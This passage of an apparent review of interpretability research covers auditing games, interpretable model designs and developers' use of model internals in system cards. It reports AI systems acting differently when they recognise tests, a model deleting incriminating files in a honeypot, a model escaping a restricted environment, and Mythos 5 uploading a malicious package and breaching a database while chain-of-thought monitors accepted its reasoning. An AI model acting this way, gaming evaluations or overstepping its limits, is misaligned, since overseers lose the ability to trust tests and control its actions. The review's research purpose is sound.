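It is hard to put equal effort into each method being compared. In AuditBench, the helper model raised the success rate of text continuation from about 35% to 58% without changing the underlying technique. Raw output from autoencoders and activation oracles was also too long and noisy for agents to use until Sheshadri and colleagues filtered it in several stages. A method can therefore do worse simply because nobody has spent enough time making it usable. It can also do better because it was developed on some of the models used to test it. The researchers developed their tools partly on 12 of the 56 models, including the one that was sceptical of regulation.

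AuditBench uses automated agents because human auditors are scarce and cannot repeat a test once they know the answer. But a ranking of tools for agents may not hold for expert humans. The January 2026 digest reports that automated agents missed subtle sabotage in audits before a model's release, and that people had to read the transcripts to find it.

To measure the value of seeing a model's internals, researchers would have to give both sides the same training data and the same original model, and let only one side see the activations. The first auditing game did not do this. A company that has all three also needs to know what tools for examining internals add to the data and original model, whereas an outside tester with only a chat window may want to know how much additional access would help.

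The definition of success can also favour one side. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed Bricken and colleagues' scoring rules because the old ones gave too little credit to agents that found the motive through the model's internals. That seems reasonable, but it makes the two sets of results hard to compare. The researchers also chose an auditor model that had not learned about the original game, so that it could not reproduce the answer from its training.

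The hardest requirement is that a planted trait should resemble one that arises naturally. Researchers usually plant a trait by briefly training a finished model on examples of it, which can leave obvious traces. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave small language models one of three harmless traits: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often.

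Activation oracles still identified the trait more easily in some models than in others. They succeeded in 41% of attempts on average, but in only 11% when Szablewski and colleagues worked the trait into one stage of the model's normal training. The researchers also trained fresh models on conversations produced by models from another family that had a trait. These students showed the trait about as often as their teachers, but oracles identified it in only 16% of attempts. The rate also depended on how the teacher had been trained, and it was around 6% for some groups of students.

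In the same study, an investigator who saw only the models' answers to unrelated questions found almost nothing about most of the models. The test favored the oracles, because they could compare each model with the original and the investigator could not choose the questions. A few questions about dinner would probably have exposed the preference for Italian food.

These models had only about a billion weights each, and their planted traits were things like a preference for lasagne rather than a plan to deceive. Even so, the study gives good reason to distrust any ranking of methods based on a single way of planting traits. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models made in many ways, including students of other models, and reporting how strongly each model shows its trait. They expect that traits acquired earlier in training would be even harder to detect.

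## Models built to be understood, and what they cost in performance

In most of the studies so far, researchers took a finished network and tried to work out what it does. A developer could instead train a model to be readable from the start, as Rudin recommends. The usual objection is that readable models perform worse. How much worse depends on the data and on which part of the model people want to read.

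### Simple models on tables of data

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her evidence comes mainly from tables whose columns already mean something, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. Her best-known example is a short list of rules for predicting whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
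2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found these rules in under a minute by minimising

$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On the Florida data, the rules' rates of true and false alarms are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin suspects people could read it easily if its owner published it. The example is good evidence against keeping the formula secret, but it provides little evidence about complex models that learn from data.

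Two of her other cases do involve such models. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead and won a prize, and she reports that readable models performed as well as black boxes. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' scores differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and reprocessing it. Comparing scores on a fixed dataset doesn't measure this advantage of readable models.

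Rudin explains these results with the Rashomon effect that Breiman described. If many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. This is plausible for outcomes as hard to predict as arrests, where even the best model makes many mistakes. It is less plausible where one type of model performs much better than the rest.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) gives a slightly less favourable picture. It discusses additive models, which predict with a sum of separate curves, one for each column:

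$$F(x) = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

A doctor could look at the curve for age and see exactly how age changes the prediction, whatever the other columns contain. These models remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones. But boosted trees, another opaque type of model, generally do better than neural networks on tables. They combine many decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones, which makes them much harder to read than a single tree.

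### Why text and images are harder

An additive model cannot represent an outcome that depends on a combination of columns. For two columns that are each 0 or 1, its predictions always satisfy

$$F(0,0) + F(1,1) = F(0,1) + F(1,0)$$

A model that adds up one curve per column cannot learn to answer 1 when two binary columns differ and 0 when they match. Its outputs for the two matching cases must have the same total as its outputs for the two differing cases, while the correct totals are 0 and 2. Adding a curve for every pair of columns solves this problem. But a picture of 256 by 256 pixels has more than two billion pairs of pixels, and recognising a duck requires combining far more than two pixels.

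Text also lacks columns with a fixed meaning. Age means the same thing in every row of a medical table, but the fifth word of a sentence could be anything. Word order matters too, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but mean different things. A language model therefore has to construct useful variables before it can predict anything, and people find this step hard to interpret. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm makes a real difference for images and speech, which arrive as raw pixels and sounds.

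She still thinks readable models are possible there. Her example is a bird classifier that compares parts of a photograph with prototypes from its training images, such as the throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities. It is about as accurate as the ordinary networks it is based on. However, the prototypes come at the end of an otherwise ordinary network, so a person can follow the last step of the decision but not how the network calculated the similarities.

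### Language models with named concepts

Some language models have the same limitation. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reviews several designs, including the concept bottleneck, a layer that converts the input into scores for named concepts before the model gives an answer. A bird classifier might first estimate "webbed feet" and "long bill", then choose a label from these estimates alone. If the list of concepts leaves out something useful, accuracy falls. Newer designs therefore add a side channel for information the named concepts miss, which improves performance but makes the model's answers depend partly on unnamed information.

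Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a model of this type with 8 billion weights, Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. They first built software that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with concepts from a library of over 33,000. They then placed a concept layer between the transformer and its output, so that the score of each possible token $y$ is a sum:

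$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_i c_i\,(e_i\cdot w_y) + r\cdot w_y$$

Here $c_i$ is the amount of concept $i$, $e_i$ is its direction, $w_y$ holds the output weights for the token, and $r$ is everything the named concepts leave out. If the model writes "dose", a user can see how much a concept such as "medicine" contributed and reduce that concept's contribution.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. They found a small loss in performance that did not grow with scale, while their measures of interpretability improved. The concept layer holds 4% of Steerling-8B's weights. In a tiny model of the same type described in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), the total number of parameters rose 44%, from 4.21 million to 6.07 million. These figures fit the claim that the relative overhead shrinks as models grow.

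Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is a respectable result, but it doesn't measure how much the concepts reduce performance, because the models also differ in training data and design.

The more serious limitation is that the concepts enter only after the transformer has done most of its computation. They help explain why the model produced one word rather than another, but not how it computed the concepts. An auditor looking for a hidden motive would also have to consider that it could be in $r$.

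### A transformer with most of its connections removed

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the computation itself readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights they kept fell during training, from all of them to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. With so few connections for each neuron, the model cannot easily spread one concept over many neurons.

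The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of the model's parts, or circuit, that could still do it with every other part frozen at its average activation. A circuit usually had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a typical probability of $e^{-0.15} \approx 86\%$. They measured a circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights that connect its parts. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, or dense, model with a similar overall loss. Switching off just the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on those parts.

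One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model does this as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, and copies the value of the second.
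3. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

The head divides its attention according to

$$A_j = \frac{e^{k_j}}{\sum_m e^{k_m}}$$

where $k_j$ is the strength of the first neuron's signal at token $j$. Suppose the signal is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The opening mark then gets $e^5/(e^5+9) \approx 94\%$ of the attention. If the second neuron's value there is $+1$ for a double mark and $-1$ for a single one, and 0 everywhere else, the head copies either $0.94$ or $-0.94$. The complete circuit has 12 parts and nine connections.

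A second circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, led to a prediction that nobody had tested. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 200 tokens they give 0.01, which is less than a single bracket gives among 20. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A tester without access to the circuit could have found this weakness by trying long lists, but the circuit gave the researchers a reason to try them.

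These are favourable examples, because Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple. Even the main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers doubt they could have traced the circuit without knowing the task.

Gao and colleagues estimate that the models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and to run as dense models of similar ability. AI chips are fast mainly because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second this way, and about 60 trillion by other means. These models' nonzero weights are scattered among zeros, so they do not fit into such blocks. Better software could help, but the researchers argue that even purpose-built hardware could not make these models as efficient as dense ones.

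The researchers also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. When they made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, it became both more capable and easier to interpret.

### Small circuits that miss what the model does

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only some sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

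Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task. In the normal task, a sentence such as "when Leo ran," should continue with "he" and one about Rita with "she". In the nonsense version, the right answers were "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. The search still found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, though it had about 30 parts, compared with about 10 for the normal task. The model had presumably never learned the nonsense task, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do other things.

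In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can get all of these right by using the first person's gender, or by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person's. The second strategy fails whenever the genders match. The full model was right in 81% of those cases, but the search often found circuits that failed on almost all of them.

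Drori blames the search method and does not conclude that sparse training is a mistake. Drori also switched parts off completely because this gave smaller circuits, and that may be part of the problem. Freezing them at their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits, but the circuit for "he" and "she" would then have had about 100 parts. This makes the 16-fold reduction harder to interpret, since a smaller circuit is not necessarily a better explanation.

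Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, found the text where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a short program describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the program said it mattered. To pass, this had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else could undo at most 25%. They tested each description on several sets of new text:

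| Model | Share of nonzero weights that passed reliably |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense language model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models share an architecture and training data, so the comparison between them is the most informative. It supports the claim that sparse training makes a model easier to read. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack a reliable description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does. Some of the failures may be due to the programs, which could check for particular words but not meanings.

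### Making few neurons active at once

Another option, which sacrifices less performance, is to keep the connections and limit how many neurons can be active. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can affect the output for any given token.

The researchers scored readability by how well neuron descriptions written by a language model predicted the neurons' activity in new passages. The sparse model scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.5 for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many MLP neurons to match the dense model's loss. It also has to calculate all 8,192 activations to find the eight largest, so it saves less computing power than it would if it calculated only those eight.

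The researchers estimate that going from 64 active neurons to eight requires a layer only about 2.3 times wider, which they take to suggest that larger readable models may be practical. But that estimate compares two sparse models, so the eightfold increase is the better guide to what replacing a dense model would require. That increase is still far smaller than what removing most of the weights requires, though their experiments cover only small models and simple stories.

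### Three kinds of cost

A model built to be understood may be less capable than a conventional one developed on the same budget. The developer may instead spend more on computing to reach the same capability, or researchers may have to spend more time designing and studying the model.

| Design | Capability at equal compute | Extra compute or size | Researchers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule lists for tables | Often about the same | Usually small, but finding the best rules can be hard | Experts must choose meaningful columns |
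| Concept layer (Steerling-8B) | Slightly lower | 4% of the weights | Building a library of over 33,000 concepts |
| Few active neurons | Lower at the same width | Eight times as many MLP neurons | Software can describe the neurons |
| Few nonzero weights | Much lower | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | About a day for each simple circuit |

The first two drawbacks are the same disadvantage measured in different ways. In the scaling formula from the section on mathematics, the part of the loss that training can reduce is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is computing power. With $\alpha = 0.15$, a method that needs 100 times as much computing power to reach the same loss would have a reducible loss $100^{0.15} \approx 2$ times as high when given equal computing power. For a method that needs 1,000 times as much, the factor is about 2.8.

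The time researchers spend on each kind of model is harder to compare. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a simple scoring system by hand, before an algorithm helped. She argues that such effort is worth it to avoid a flawed model in a hospital or a court. Opaque models also take researchers' time, but only if someone decides to study them after training. A developer who doesn't plan to do that will see readability as extra work.

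The designs are also readable in different ways. Steerling-8B gives up little performance partly because it leaves most of the transformer as opaque as before. OpenAI's models give up much more because the researchers wanted to follow individual connections all the way through. The small performance loss from adding a concept layer therefore does not show that a fully readable model would also lose little.

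### Whether leading models could be built this way

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that there had been some progress on models designed to be interpretable, but that it saw no sign of the techniques becoming cheap enough for leading models. Gao and colleagues say the same about their own method. If a training run costs $100 million, a version that needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and every later use of the model would cost more too.

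Sparse models have since become somewhat more efficient to train, but not nearly enough. Drori's training code runs about three times faster than OpenAI's, which would still leave a large gap. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes sparse models with 416 million weights that predict steps in mathematical proofs, but even the sparsest keeps 10% of its weights, a hundred times the share in OpenAI's sparsest models. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed the large amount of computing required and the difficulty of scaling past tens of millions of nonzero weights as unsolved problems.

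Gao and colleagues reply that a readable model can be useful without replacing a leading one. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They then changed the sparse model's representation of quotation mark type and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar change in a second task had a weaker effect. Both models were small, but the experiment shows that understanding a readable model can help people control an opaque one. To save computing power, they suggest training a sparse partner for only a narrow but important part of a large model's behaviour, such as deception.

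Small readable models can also be used to test interpretability methods. Korznikov and colleagues used theirs to compare sparse autoencoders with transcoders, which learn to imitate what a layer does with its input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the directions transcoders found had an average similarity of 0.71 to those of the real neurons, compared with 0.47 for autoencoders. The test favours transcoders because the layer they imitated has the same structure as they do. But it uses real sentences and neurons that researchers can inspect, an advantage over tests with artificial activations.

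Another reply is that some changes may make models more readable without making them perform worse. Cammarata made almost all the last-layer neurons of InceptionV1 readable with ordinary architectural improvements. It isn't clear which ordinary changes would do the same for language models. Korznikov and colleagues tested one candidate by making their dense model's MLP layers eight times wider. The readability score rose only from 0.605 to 0.667, a difference small enough to be due to the choice of neurons.

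## How developers have used interpretability on released models

Leading developers still release opaque models, so they can learn about a model's internals only by studying it during or after training. They publish some of their findings in system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety tests that accompany new models. The best-known example is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

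### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

One of Anthropic's tests consists of 100 honeypots, invented situations that tempt a model to do something wrong. In one, the model can delete files that prove its own misconduct while nobody is logging its actions. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but in more than 80% of them it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

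Models rarely misbehave after saying they suspect a test, so testers could ignore those answers and count only the rest, but this works only if the model always mentions its suspicions. Before Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released, researchers examined its activations to find out whether unspoken suspicions also affected its behavior. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes this as the first such audit of a leading model that the company knew of.

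The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer to compare an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the finished model. On the honeypots, a feature for fake or suspicious content showed the largest increase in activity. They measured this on the text of the honeypots, without Claude's answers, so Claude's remarks about tests could not explain the increase.

They then chose 14 directions that might represent awareness of a test. Ten were autoencoder features, and four came from pairs of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". For each pair, they subtracted one activation from the other to get a direction $v$, and then steered Claude away from it:

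$$v = h_{\text{fictional}} - h_{\text{real}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here $h_{\text{fictional}}$ and $h_{\text{real}}$ are the activations at the end of the two prompts, $h$ is an activation during the test, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the change. The researchers applied the change at every token. They chose $\alpha$ by trial and error to get the largest effect that left Claude coherent, and they discarded garbled answers.

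| Test | Answers that mention a test, normally | Misbehaviour, normally | Misbehaviour with one direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Between 0% and 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent |
| Chances to take part in financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made Claude mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them, but not all, also made it misbehave, mostly at rates of 1% to 5%.

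As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random autoencoder features. This reduced the remarks about tests by less than the targeted suppression did and never led to misbehaviour, so the effect does not come from just any disturbance of that size. The control is weaker for the directions from prompt pairs, because those varied in size and the researchers had matched the random features in size only to the other autoencoder features.

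They also checked whether the features affect behaviour when nobody manipulates them. From 1,000 answers by an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, they examined those that did not mention a test. Four of the features predicted misalignment in these answers slightly better than chance. Unspoken awareness of being tested therefore seems to influence behaviour even without intervention, though it explains only a small part of the variation.

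### What the 8% measures

Suppressing a direction may change more than Claude's awareness of being tested. The feature for fake or suspicious content also makes words such as "fraud" more likely, so suppressing it might make Claude less alert to the wrongdoing in the scenario. In one case, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without the deliberation that usually precedes such an act, and Anthropic accepts that this may be because steering damaged its reasoning. Anthropic could not rule out that its directions also represented something like ethical behaviour, but considers this less likely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct.

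The figure of 8–9% is also the highest of 14 results, so chance has probably made it somewhat too high. It applies only to honeypots, and nobody knows how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real situations of this kind.

Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained part of the improvement over earlier models. Even with the most effective direction suppressed, the finished model misbehaved less on the honeypots than Sonnet 4. When it did misbehave, it mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing aims of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test reminds Claude of its principles. Accounts of these results are often simpler than the evidence allows. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote that the tests had stopped measuring alignment and "were measuring evaluation awareness", and that steering revealed misalignment at a rate of roughly 8%.

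Outsiders also disagreed about how much of the model's good behaviour was due to its awareness of being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained its low rates of deception. In an online discussion, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, one participant argued that awareness could not be the main explanation, since Claude also behaved well in tests it could not have distinguished from real use. Another replied that good behaviour in those tests proves little, because a scheming model would misbehave only rarely, when it was very confident.

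Supporters of pragmatic interpretability cite the case because a simple method helped with an urgent problem even though nobody understood the mechanism. But Nanda went too far when he dismissed the contribution of more ambitious work. The autoencoder showed that features related to fakery had become more active during training. In another experiment, with 50 longer automated conversations, one of the two directions that increased several kinds of bad behaviour was a feature from the autoencoder.

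People who want a fuller understanding of models can also cite this case. The behavioural score was perfect, but the researchers had to change the model's internals to learn how far to trust that score. Doubts remain about the 8% because nobody knows how awareness affects Claude's decisions. Anthropic suggests tracing circuits to find out.

The internal evidence was not the only warning. Anyone who read the answers could see that Claude suspected a test. Anthropic also found signs of hidden suspicion by comparing only the scores that two models gave to each possible next token:

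$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}})$$

This exaggerates the differences between the new model and the old one. Sonnet 4.5 had not called one honeypot a test, but the exaggerated version wrote that the scenario seemed designed to put it under pressure. The developers also used steering to test whether the suspicion affected behaviour.

Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, describes a similar project with model organisms that act differently when tested, which allow a better check on steering.

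### System cards in 2026

Anthropic made this kind of study a regular part of its cards. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, devotes about 30 pages to the model's internals. Early versions of the model sometimes took drastic action to finish a task. One escaped from a restricted environment and then advertised its success on public websites, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. *Section 4a*, a summary of the card, reports that features related to concealment and manipulation were regularly active during such actions, even when the model's written reasoning showed no sign of either. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki page on the model, quotes the finding that in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested.

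A feature for concealment might be active because the model intends to hide something, or because it has noticed that its action could look like concealment. The conclusion in the title of Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* is therefore uncertain, though natural.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview explains that the company withheld the model from general release largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, which testers had observed in its behaviour. Evidence from the model's internals may have had more influence on the earlier decision to let Anthropic's staff use it widely. Before that decision, a team that included interpretability researchers had 24 hours to look for signs of danger, but the checks that the wiki page lists, such as replaying a week of staff requests, mostly concerned behaviour.

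Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, its version for general use, followed in June. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless actions for a user's sake, and that its internals indicated it was aware at the time that they were transgressive. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites the card as saying that the model showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks that were especially easy to cheat on. This awareness affected how it presented its work more than the code itself. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

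Anthropic also planned to use steering in a product. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the card announced the company would steer the model in a narrow set of cases, without telling the user, so that it would not help develop rival frontier models. After strong protests, Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours. The episode shows that a developer can use steering to control users as well as to check a model.

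OpenAI relied on evidence other than interpretability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in very hard hacking exercises, Astra never attacked forbidden parts of the test system, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs. It also reports that in a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

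Astra's written reasoning also mentioned tests more often than Sol's. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had shown awareness of being tested, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Anthropic had warned about this correction because it works only if a model writes down its suspicions. Astra seems less likely to do so than earlier models, because it often writes shorter reasoning and leaves out incriminating details. It can also control its reasoning far better than they could. For example, when asked to think about anything except the question, it described a sunlit desk and then answered correctly.

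Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it could reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI was still confident enough to release Astra because it respected restrictions more often than Sol. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read activations instead of the chain of thought. Evidence from internals may be something that would have been more useful for Astra than for the other models discussed here.

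Behaviour was the main reason for each of the following decisions and ratings:

| Model | Decision or rating | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | No general release | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Claude Opus 5 | Risk from misalignment judged by comparison with Fable 5 | Not more capable overall, and no new worrying signs |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Risk from misalignment raised from "very low" to "low" | Incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems |
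| GPT-6 Astra | General release | Fewer violations in behavioural tests |

The entry for Opus 5 comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, and the higher risk rating comes from Anthropic's card for the 5.1 models.

Google treats the ability to deceive testers as a capability to measure. The *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a level for "stealth and situational awareness", which Google DeepMind tracks as models improve. Its *Frontier Safety* page links to evaluation results and plans for reducing risk, including a report on Gemini 3 Pro. These documents describe a general procedure and an older model, so they do not show what evidence Google used when it released Gemini 4.

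### The cybersecurity incidents

The incidents that raised Anthropic's risk rating happened during hacking exercises. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Claude used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Claude repeatedly wrote that everything around it was simulated.

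*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) was Anthropic's first account of three of these incidents. The company considered them closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were part of the exercise. In September, after a longer investigation and the discovery of a fourth case, Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

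The strongest evidence for this came from experiments that did not require access to activations. The researchers showed pieces of evidence from the incident one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, Claude had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed Claude's decision to upload the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. Claude then acknowledged that possibility in 88% of runs, up from 11%, but went ahead with the upload about as often as before. It abandoned the real PyPI only when a message stated outright that the server was on the public internet.

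The researchers also used two tools to read activations. The first, the natural language autoencoder, translates activations into descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which Claude referred to a simulation, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. The second tool compares an activation with those that typically come before a given word. It found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences.

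These results suggest that Claude may have had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic calls the evidence inconclusive on its own. The autoencoder also described some of Claude's answers to later questions as rationalisations, but Claude was writing arguments for continuing, so the descriptions may only have summarised the text. Researchers could measure how often the autoencoder wrongly describes an environment as real by applying it to an exercise that really is simulated.

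The internal evidence therefore gave some support to a conclusion based mainly on transcripts and replays. Anthropic's researchers put the most trust in Claude's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because they had the most experience interpreting these. But a second source would be valuable, because new monitors that read the chain of thought missed the Mythos 5 incident when the researchers tested them. The monitors accepted Claude's arguments that the environment was simulated. A monitor that read activations might have been less affected by those arguments, though nobody has shown that it would have caught this case.

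### Problems that nobody finds

The Sonnet 4.5 audit and the incident investigation show that developers can use evidence from a model's internals in the short time before a release or after something has gone wrong. These two cases can't show how often the methods miss a problem. To calculate a miss rate, researchers would have to know how many problems a released model has, and they know this only for traits they planted themselves, as in the auditing games.

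Incidents occasionally expose problems that audits missed. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release did not reveal how severely misaligned Mythos 5 was, even though the model's card described both reckless actions and internal signs that the model recognised them as wrong. The company had never tested the model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality. Tools that read activations could not make up for this gap because they can examine a model only in situations where somebody runs it, which is also one of the main weaknesses of behavioural tests.

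Most of these reports also come from the companies that sell the models. These companies choose which experiments to publish, and outsiders usually cannot repeat them because the weights are secret. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a review of system cards, concludes that readers can only partly trace how a company got from its measurements to its decision. Anthropic has made its account easier to check by letting METR, an independent evaluator, investigate the incidents with access to staff and a wide range of transcripts, and by publishing the Mythos 5 transcript.

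### What the law requires

The main AI laws require tests, procedures and reports, but not an account of a model's mechanisms. The EU AI Act requires developers to conduct and document adversarial testing and safety evaluations, as ConductAtlas notes in its commentary on a Google model card. The strictest of these duties apply to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act's voluntary code of practice describes how companies can comply through risk assessments, evaluations, safeguards and reports. Developers may include interpretability in their evaluations but do not have to.

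The Act also gives people affected by certain important decisions, such as those about credit, a right to an explanation. The explanation covers the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, which a company can usually describe without knowing what any neuron does.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. A company could comply with either law by testing behaviour alone.
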